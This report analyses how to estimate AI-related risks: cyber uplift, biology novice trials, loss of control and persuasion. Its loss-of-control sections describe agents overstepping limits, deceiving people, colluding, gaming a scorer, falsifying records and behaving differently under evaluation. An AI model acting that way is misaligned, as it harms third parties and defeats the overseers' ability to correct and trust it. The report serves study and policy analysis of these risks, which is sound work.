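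SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an increase in most of them was likely from the start. The finding of an increase in seven of the nine therefore can't be generalized to all cyberattacks. At least eight of the nine results also come from simulated experts.

Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools would mislead or slow skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the procedure also contributed. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which pulled up the average. The simulated experts' estimates often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where the predicted effect of AI was small. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes companies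 or governments safer from these attacks.

Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario for smaller businesses, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Once the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

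The human experts also disagreed with each other, much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the spread of their estimates widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Quantities may have varied more partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a number of attackers has no upper limit. A few very high estimates pulled the average total above at least three quarters of the simulated results.

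The experts' stated confidence did not reliably show whose figures were unusual. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's might reasonably give a wider range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08, almost none, to 0.8. One expert's figure for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline.

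Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models are already useful for comparisons, such as which attacks or steps to defend against first. That is reasonable where human and simulated experts agree on the direction of an effect. But even the direction needs checking, because the lopsided ranges may have turned small increases into decreases. The effect of AI on total cyber losses belongs under uncertainty, by the standard that independent estimates of a risk should converge.

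### What records of cyberattacks leave out

Data on cybercrime are poor, even though it is common. Attackers don't publish their costs, their failures or the size of their organisations, and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Estimating the probability that an attack succeeds requires counting failed attempts as well as successful ones, and many failures go unnoticed.

This makes it hard to separate the factors even where total losses are known. In the invented example, 100 groups making ten attempts each with a 2% success rate produce 20 successful attacks a year. So do 20 groups making five attempts each with a 20% success rate. Someone who sees only the victims can't tell the two cases apart. If AI then brings in 50 new groups like the existing ones, they add ten successful attacks in the first case and 50 in the second. Good records of past losses can therefore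 support a forecast while a crime is stable, but they don't show how a new technology will change it.

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. Murray and colleagues give the example of Clop, a ransomware group that used to both lock and steal its victims' files and now increasingly only steals them. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their calculations because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders, and they assumed that attackers can get around any safeguards on the models. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Their report therefore describes what could happen if defenders did not adapt, which is useful for planning but is not a forecast of next year's losses.

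Extreme damage is also hard to measure because it may be too rare to appear in the records. In the invented example, there were 20 successful attacks a year before AI. If one success in 10,000 spread out of control and cost $10 billion, the average damage per success would rise by $1 million and the expected annual harm would triple, from $10 million to about $30 million. Yet such an attack would happen about once in 500 years, so ten years of records would almost certainly not include one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes difficult to judge intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately.

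The formula also requires a single unit of harm. SaferAI chose US dollars, though it recognises that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical injuries and even deaths. Two analysts could agree on how often criminals will shut down a hospital's computers and still disagree about how to compare delayed surgery with lost revenue. This disagreement is a form of ambiguity, which better crime statistics would not remove.

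A kind of attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. If somebody has at least described the attack, an analyst can work around this by estimating the new number of attackers directly. If nobody has thought of the attack, there is nothing to estimate, and Murray and colleagues say that such cases need a different approach. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations could anticipate more of these attacks than they do. It describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't even list misuse scenarios systematically, and doing so could reduce some of their ignorance about misuse.

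### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological misuse has almost no record of attacks to count, so researchers have concentrated on measuring uplift directly. They began with written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether such a model would enable a beginner to do practical laboratory work they could not do otherwise.

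*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, chosen to represent skills that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

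The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The lack of filters is partly realistic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download and modify.

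The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

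With so few successes, the test is weak. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as the trial's most demanding measure. A person with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

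The individual tasks give some evidence of a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on one core task, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. The same model estimated the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself three times would not give a valid estimate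 of that uplift.

Together, the results suggest that AI models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help under these conditions, and probably did not triple their success on a typical task. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during set hours. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so the trial can't show whether someone could organise a whole project alone.

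The trial also offers a rare check on expert judgement, on which SaferAI's method depends. Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the novices in the internet group and 27% of those in the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. The trial was too small to show whether the forecasters had also overestimated the difference that AI makes. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which falls within the trial's wide interval.

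### Why written tests give higher figures

A second study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), produced a much larger estimate. Novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with no laboratory work. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
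|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory, over eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per problem |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Measure | Completing practical tasks | Answering questions and solving problems |
| Estimated uplift | 1.42-fold per typical task | 4.16-fold |
| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two figures are compatible because a person can answer a question correctly and still be unable to carry out the work. The computer study was also less tightly controlled. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one task each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the test questions online. Even so, an interval with a lower bound of 2.63 is strong evidence that AI helped people with these written problems.

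On several tests, the AI models did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one widely used virology test, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices' results could improve as people get better at using AI, even without better models.

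There are two main explanations for the gap between written tests and laboratory results. One is that practical work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The other is that the models gave bad advice, which a beginner may not know enough to recognize. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong.

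Both explanations are probably partly true, but their relative importance affects how quickly the results go out of date. More accurate models would directly reduce the problem of bad advice, but they might do less for manual skill unless people also get better ways to learn by demonstration. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 therefore measures how much those mid-2025 models helped, and is only weak evidence about their successors.

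Both studies also focused on novices, so even a precise figure from them would not settle how much AI increases the danger from someone with years of training. An experienced biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help experts in different ways and by different amounts. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo of RAND says nobody knows which actor would try to exploit AI's biological abilities first.

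### From a task to an attack

Even a perfect measurement of task uplift would fill in only part of SaferAI's formula. The probability that an attack succeeds also depends on technical and operational barriers that no trial can safely reproduce from start to finish. RAND describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway, and says the danger of the whole pathway is very hard to test. The number of attackers and attempts depends on motives, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure.

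Motives may matter more than skill in the misuse of AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, and that the people who want to carry them out seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. The worry is that AI might give more of these people the expertise they lack. How much harm this would cause depends on how many such people there are, and nobody has a reliable count.

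Murray and colleagues note in their paper on the method that the absence of attacks does limit how common they can be. The limit is loose, because even if a certain kind of attack happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, while the question is whether AI will change it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found fivefold uplift. An invented example shows how these figures could be consistent. If novices' laboratory skill limits the routes to an outbreak that make up a quarter of the total likelihood, multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2. But the one-quarter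 share is a judgement, and the laboratory trial provides no evidence for it.

The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's predictions. Some forecasters may have just moved towards the group, so the narrower range is weak evidence that the likelihood of an outbreak is well understood.

Misuse therefore divides into parts that belong under different conditions:

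| Part of the hazard | Available evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| How much a given model helps a given group with a defined task | Randomised trials | Risk, if the trials are large enough |
| Next year's losses from a common and stable type of cybercrime | Records of past attacks, with gaps | Close to risk |
| How many people will attempt an attack using AI, and who they are | Sparse records and expert judgement | Uncertainty |
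| How attackers and defenders will adapt | Past examples and expert judgement | Uncertainty |
| How likely the most damaging attacks are | Few or no cases | Uncertainty |
| How to compare deaths, fear and financial losses | Arguments about values | Ambiguity |
| Kinds of attack that nobody has described | None | Ignorance |

Task uplift belongs under risk only for models, people and tasks similar to those in the trial. More powerful models tend to appear before a trial is finished, so uplift from the newest ones remains partly uncertain.

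### Are uncertain numbers still worth publishing?

SaferAI accepts most of these limitations but still thinks analysts should publish numbers, mainly because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. In the invented cyber example, two experts' totals differed sixteenfold because one gave twice the other's figure for every factor. Two other experts could differ by the same amount if they agreed on the probability of success and the damage, but one expected four times as many attackers, each making four times as many attempts. Someone who heard only that one expert was "very worried" and the other "somewhat worried" could not tell these cases apart. The separate figures show that the second pair should study criminals' plans and resources, and that another test of AI capabilities would not help them much.

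Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues point out that it is hard to test a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but a predicted tenfold rise in losses would be visible in later records. Testing works best for large effects, because ransom payments vary so much from year to year that a 50% rise could be missed. Better defences could also hide a real increase in attackers' abilities. SaferAI intends the method for misuse, manipulation and loss of control, but doesn't claim that it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to the labour market.

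A total can mislead people if it circulates without the assumptions behind it. Stirling's comparison of energy studies shows how easily narrow published ranges can hide large differences in method. A minister who hears that AI will add $20 million a year to losses from some crime may not ask whether the estimate accounts for new defences or whether it came from human experts.

SaferAI's argument is convincing for the separate factors but much weaker for the total. Analysts who publish each expert's figures and reasons are giving the plural and conditional advice that Stirling recommends, in numerical form. Readers can then change an assumption and see how the result changes. Averaging everything into a single expected loss removes that information and makes an uncertain quantity look measured.

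## Why is the probability of losing control of AI uncertain?

People can describe the outcome of losing control of AI, which in the worst case is that humans never regain it. That has never happened, so there is no record of how often it occurs, as there is for the kinds of misuse that appear in crime records. Researchers also disagree about what evidence to use instead. By the tests for placing a hazard, loss of control therefore seems to belong under uncertainty.

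Even the assessors with the best access avoid giving a probability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concentrating on agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps of a task on their own. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also uses words instead of a number, describing another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Words avoid false precision, but one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

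### Which past cases are comparable?

Deriving a probability from past cases requires choosing a reference class, the group of cases that the new one supposedly resembles. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained under human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a very different comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, he asked an audience in November 2026 how humans could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

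An invented calculation shows how much the choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event from a short record. If the event has happened in s of n past cases, then

probability next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates an event's probability from past cases, starting from the assumption that every possible rate is equally likely. An analyst who counts 98 earlier technologies, none of which escaped human control, gets a 1/100, or 1%, probability of losing control of AI. If she merges those technologies into eight broad families, such as electricity and transport, she gets 10%. Another analyst counts ten encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, finds that the weaker side lost control of its future in eight of them, and gets 9/12, or 75%.

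Analysts disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count as evidence, so better records would not settle the probability of losing control of AI. Comparisons with earlier technologies are weak because those technologies did not pursue goals over many steps. Comparisons with people who lost out to stronger rivals also have a clear weakness, since those people had not built their rivals.

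AI systems also change too quickly for anyone to build up a record of them. An airline's past safety helps predict its future safety because next year's planes will closely resemble this year's. METR, by contrast, expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its assessment.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided the best measurements so far of agents going beyond their instructions. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes one of them. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to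 pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agents were trying to complete the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet, which it had considered acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Experience with the older models had been a poor guide to the newer ones.

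METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the other, larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

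These figures give several different rates. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. Of all the agents launched, a few per cent at most did. Since the agents recruited one another, an analyst could also count the whole attack as one event, just as one can count the three Fukushima meltdowns as a single accident.

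### Why 10 in 122 is not the probability of losing control

AISI's figure of 10 in 122, or 8.2%, measures how often agents acted outside the scope of the test, not the probability of losing control. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the security alert, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. If losing control means that people cannot readily correct a system, AISI arguably saw no cases, although the behaviour had begun three days before anyone noticed it.

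The figure also averages across models that behaved very differently. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

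If AISI had tested Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the total would have been higher without any model behaving differently. The other five models could still be unsafe, even though none misbehaved in 44 runs. If they misbehaved in 6% of such runs, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no cases in 44.

The test conditions were unusual too. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended task. Both probably raised the rate of misbehaviour, but they do not explain everything, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

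The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval around 8.2% would be about 4% to 15%. The true margin of error is wider because misbehaviour in one run could lead to misbehaviour in later ones.

The rate per year depends on the number of runs as well as the rate per run. If 8.2% of runs included an unsanctioned action, 100 independent runs under the same conditions would almost certainly include at least one. A fault that caused a disaster in one run in a billion would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in a billion runs.

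An unsanctioned action becomes a catastrophe only if people miss it or fail to stop it, and the damage is beyond repair. AISI's runs contain no examples of this, so estimates of the probabilities of those later steps have to come from other sources.

### When a model can recognise a test

Even if AISI had repeated its test thousands of times with independent runs, the result might not carry over to ordinary use. A model may recognise that somebody is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Police records would be similarly misleading about a person who drives carefully only when a police car is behind them.

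Models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

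This shows what models can do when asked. The evidence on whether they think about being tested without a prompt comes mostly from their written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about tests in up to a third of the runs that checked for scheming. Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also reports significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, the model behind 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, and says the model does not always express that awareness.

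A simple formula shows what this does to a test result. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and b its rate when it does not. Then

rate seen in tests = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and recognises 80% of them as tests. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, it must misbehave in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it misbehaves only when it recognises a test, perhaps because nothing real is at stake, it misbehaves in 1.25% of the tests it recognises and none of the others. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, and behaves in real use as it does in tests it doesn't recognise, its rate of misbehaviour in real use could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. For a model that recognises 99% of tests, the upper limit is 100%. Running more tests would make the 1% figure more precise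 but would not narrow this range.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress thoughts of being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the "compliance gap", the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it does not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

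Both sets of findings can be true, since they concern different models and situations. The finding about explicit remarks is also limited, because it does not cover cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it had noticed the test while it was working. Some researchers have therefore trained a model to add a harmless annotation to its code whenever it believes it is in a test, but this method reveals recognition only in models specially trained to show it.

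The problem already affects formal assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues what its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often. In AISI's case, nobody yet knows the direction of any bias, because AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the scenario was fictional. The agents might behave better in real use if they thought it was a game, but the test may have been a fair sample of their behaviour if they knew it was real.

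### Can analysts model loss of control like other hazards?

SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control as well as misuse. In the method's general form, Murray and colleagues multiply how often something starts a dangerous sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm if it does. Engineers have two established tools for working out such sequences. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts with one failure and works forwards. Nuclear engineers fill gaps in their data with expert judgement, so a lack of past catastrophes need not prevent an estimate.

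This argument is good when the parts of a system have their own failure records. A reactor contains pumps and valves of familiar types, and engineers can count how often each type fails. Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong, as Stirling's comparison of predicted and observed meltdowns suggests. For AI, there is evidence only about the early steps towards losing control. Tests and incidents give some idea of how often agents start to misbehave, and researchers can plant violations and count how many a monitoring system catches. But they have no cases from which to estimate how often people would fail to regain control from a capable system that was trying to keep it, or how much harm would follow.

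SaferAI's procedure also needs changing for loss of control, as it does for a kind of attack that has never happened. Without AI, the harm from losing control of it is zero by definition, so experts have no baseline to adjust.

The probability is also harder to estimate when agents can cooperate. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a 1% chance of joining an attack, about ten would normally join, and it would be extraordinarily unlikely for 30 or more to join. If the agents can recruit one another, hundreds may join, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI meant those agents to run in isolation, and an analyst who had modelled them that way would have treated the actual event as practically impossible.

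Even the count of incidents may be unreliable. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified parts of them. The examples it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

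People can also blame AI for events it did not cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that after a series of US computer outages in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks, that data on harm from AI are scarce, and that other hazards may require adaptations. Their claim about loss of control is therefore an aim rather than a result. The modelling could still be worthwhile, because analysts drawing the tree have to specify which safeguard must fail for each disaster to happen. They would learn which safeguards to test even if they never trusted the final probability.

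### How well do people agree about the outcome?

Placing loss of control under uncertainty assumes that people agree about what it is. Few would dispute that it would be a disaster if humans permanently lost the power to correct AI systems, but people agree less about milder cases. Russell says "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and gives the OpenAI incident as an example. AISI stresses that no model escaped the test environment in its own incident. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under that definition, whether humans lost control in July 2026 depends on whether stopping the agents after several days counts as stopping them reliably.

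The record contains either several events in one year or none, depending on how loss of control is defined. Near misses make counting harder still. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

Much of this disagreement is only about words. Researchers could separately count unsanctioned actions, actions that continue after operators try to stop them, and permanent losses of control. Russell and a sceptic could then accept the same three numbers, even if they used different names for them.

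Uncertainty is the right main condition for a sudden and severe loss of control, but it describes gradual loss of control less completely. Suppose a company hands more and more decisions to AI systems because the results are good, until none of its employees could take over again. One person may call this loss of control and another sensible delegation, even if they agree on every fact about the company, so the gradual kind also involves ambiguity. Some routes to an outcome that everyone would call a disaster may also be unknown, since AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did.

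### Choosing without a probability

A developer still has to decide what to do with a new model. One approach is scenario analysis, in which planners describe several possible futures and consider how each option would turn out in each, without estimating how likely the futures are. In the invented example below, the developer can release the model to everyone, release it in stages to a growing number of users, or hold it back. The two scenarios differ in whether people can control the model. The figures are losses, including the benefits people miss while they wait.

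| Option | System proves controllable | System proves uncontrollable | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Staged release | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Hold | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Holding the model back minimises the worst loss. Regret is calculated as it was for the flood wall. If the system proves uncontrollable, the smallest available loss is 30, so full release has a regret of 70 and staged release has a regret of 10. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours staged release.

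Someone who is willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses. Let p be the probability that the system proves uncontrollable. The expected loss is 100p for release, 10 + 30p for staged release and 30 for holding. Release and staged release are equal when

100p = 10 + 30p, so p = 1/7

and staged release and holding are equal when

10 + 30p = 30, so p = 2/3

Staged release has the lowest expected loss for any probability of losing control between about 14% and 67%. An expert who estimates 20% and another who estimates 60% can therefore give the developer the same advice. A decision may need only a range, and narrowing 20–60% to a single figure would not change this one.

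The range depends heavily on the losses. Suppose an uncontrollable system would cause losses of 1,000 after full release and 400 after staged release, with the other figures unchanged. Staged release is then best only between about 1.6% and 5.1%. The experts who said 20% and 60% now favour holding, and minimising regret also leads to holding. But two others who say 1% and 3%, and would both have chosen full release before, now disagree. If the loss from holding were 60 instead of 30 in the original table, staged release would be better than holding at any probability.

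The two rules that don't use probabilities also have weaknesses. Minimising the worst loss leads to holding the model back even if the chance of an uncontrollable system is one in a million and the expected loss from release is tiny. Minimising regret can lead to a different choice when an option that nobody wants is added. Suppose the developer could also abandon the line of research, losing 80 if the system would have been controllable and nothing otherwise. The smallest possible loss in the uncontrollable case is now zero, so the largest regrets become 100 for release, 40 for staged release, 30 for holding and 80 for abandoning the research. The rule now selects holding instead of staged release, although the losses from those two options are the same as before.

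The table also oversimplifies staged release. The smaller loss of 40 depends on the developer noticing trouble early and still being able to withdraw the model.

### Resilience or precaution?

Supporters of resilience and supporters of precaution disagree mainly about the size of these losses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that even very capable AI will affect the world slowly, because organisations take years or decades to change how they work, and that this leaves time to learn from failures. They expect people to keep control with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access. They want governments to gain technical expertise and collect reports of incidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers,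 arguing that this would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few possible points of failure.

The AISI incident partly supports them, because ordinary precautions worked. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. But AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The incidents also weaken the argument from slow adoption, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that nobody outside OpenAI had adopted.

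Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents like those at Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, IBTimes UK reports. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and called for slower AI development. Because he gave a timeframe, people will be able to check whether agents reach that level. But he gave no probability, and his company would gain or lose from the rules that follow.

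Both policies have drawbacks. Resilience lets some harm happen so that people can learn from it, which does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible. Precaution delays the technology's benefits, including better defences, and may fail if only some developers take part. Suppose one developer holds its model back but a rival releases an equally dangerous one. In the original table, the loss from holding would then be 30 if the systems proved controllable and perhaps 130 if they did not, which is worse than release in both cases. A developer acting alone therefore has a much weaker case for holding than a group that can agree to do so, and Amodei's proposal includes greater cooperation.

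Supporters of both policies can agree on incident reports, monitoring and limits on agents' access, which are useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They disagree about whether developers should publish models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor see open models as a way to spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, though they recognise that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the decision to publish is closer to a choice between full release and holding. With the losses in the original table, the break-point between those two options is 30%. The experts who said 20% and 60% agreed on staged release, but here the first would advise full release and the second would advise holding.

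## Which AI harms are ambiguous because people disagree about what counts as harm?

People can know how often something happens and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Stirling calls this combination of sound probabilities and disputed outcomes ambiguity. It can look contradictory unless the event is described in neutral terms, because nobody can estimate how likely an outcome is without first defining it. For example, observers can agree that a conversation moved someone's opinion by ten points, and count how often this happens, without agreeing on whether to call it manipulation.

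Suppose a company records 1,000 conversations in which a chatbot argued for a policy. The chatbot made a false claim in 400 of them, and in 120 of those the listener also changed their mind. Someone who thinks every false claim does harm would put the rate of harm at 40%. Someone who objects only when the listener also changes their mind would put it at 12%, and someone who regards all this as normal political argument would put it at zero. All three accept the same counts but disagree about what harm is, so recording more conversations would not settle their disagreement.

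People disagree about whether some effects of AI are harmful at all. They may argue about how bad a reactor meltdown would be, but they agree that it would cause harm.

### An experiment on persuasion

Persuasion is a good test case because researchers have measured it unusually well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers added a follow-up survey in November.

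In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and then rated their agreement again. A computer randomly assigned participants to discuss the position with an AI model or a human persuader, or to discuss a neutral topic with an AI as a control. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes.

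The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions about 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The other persuaders did worse:

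| Persuader | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|
| Championship debaters | 6.0 |
| Championship debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |
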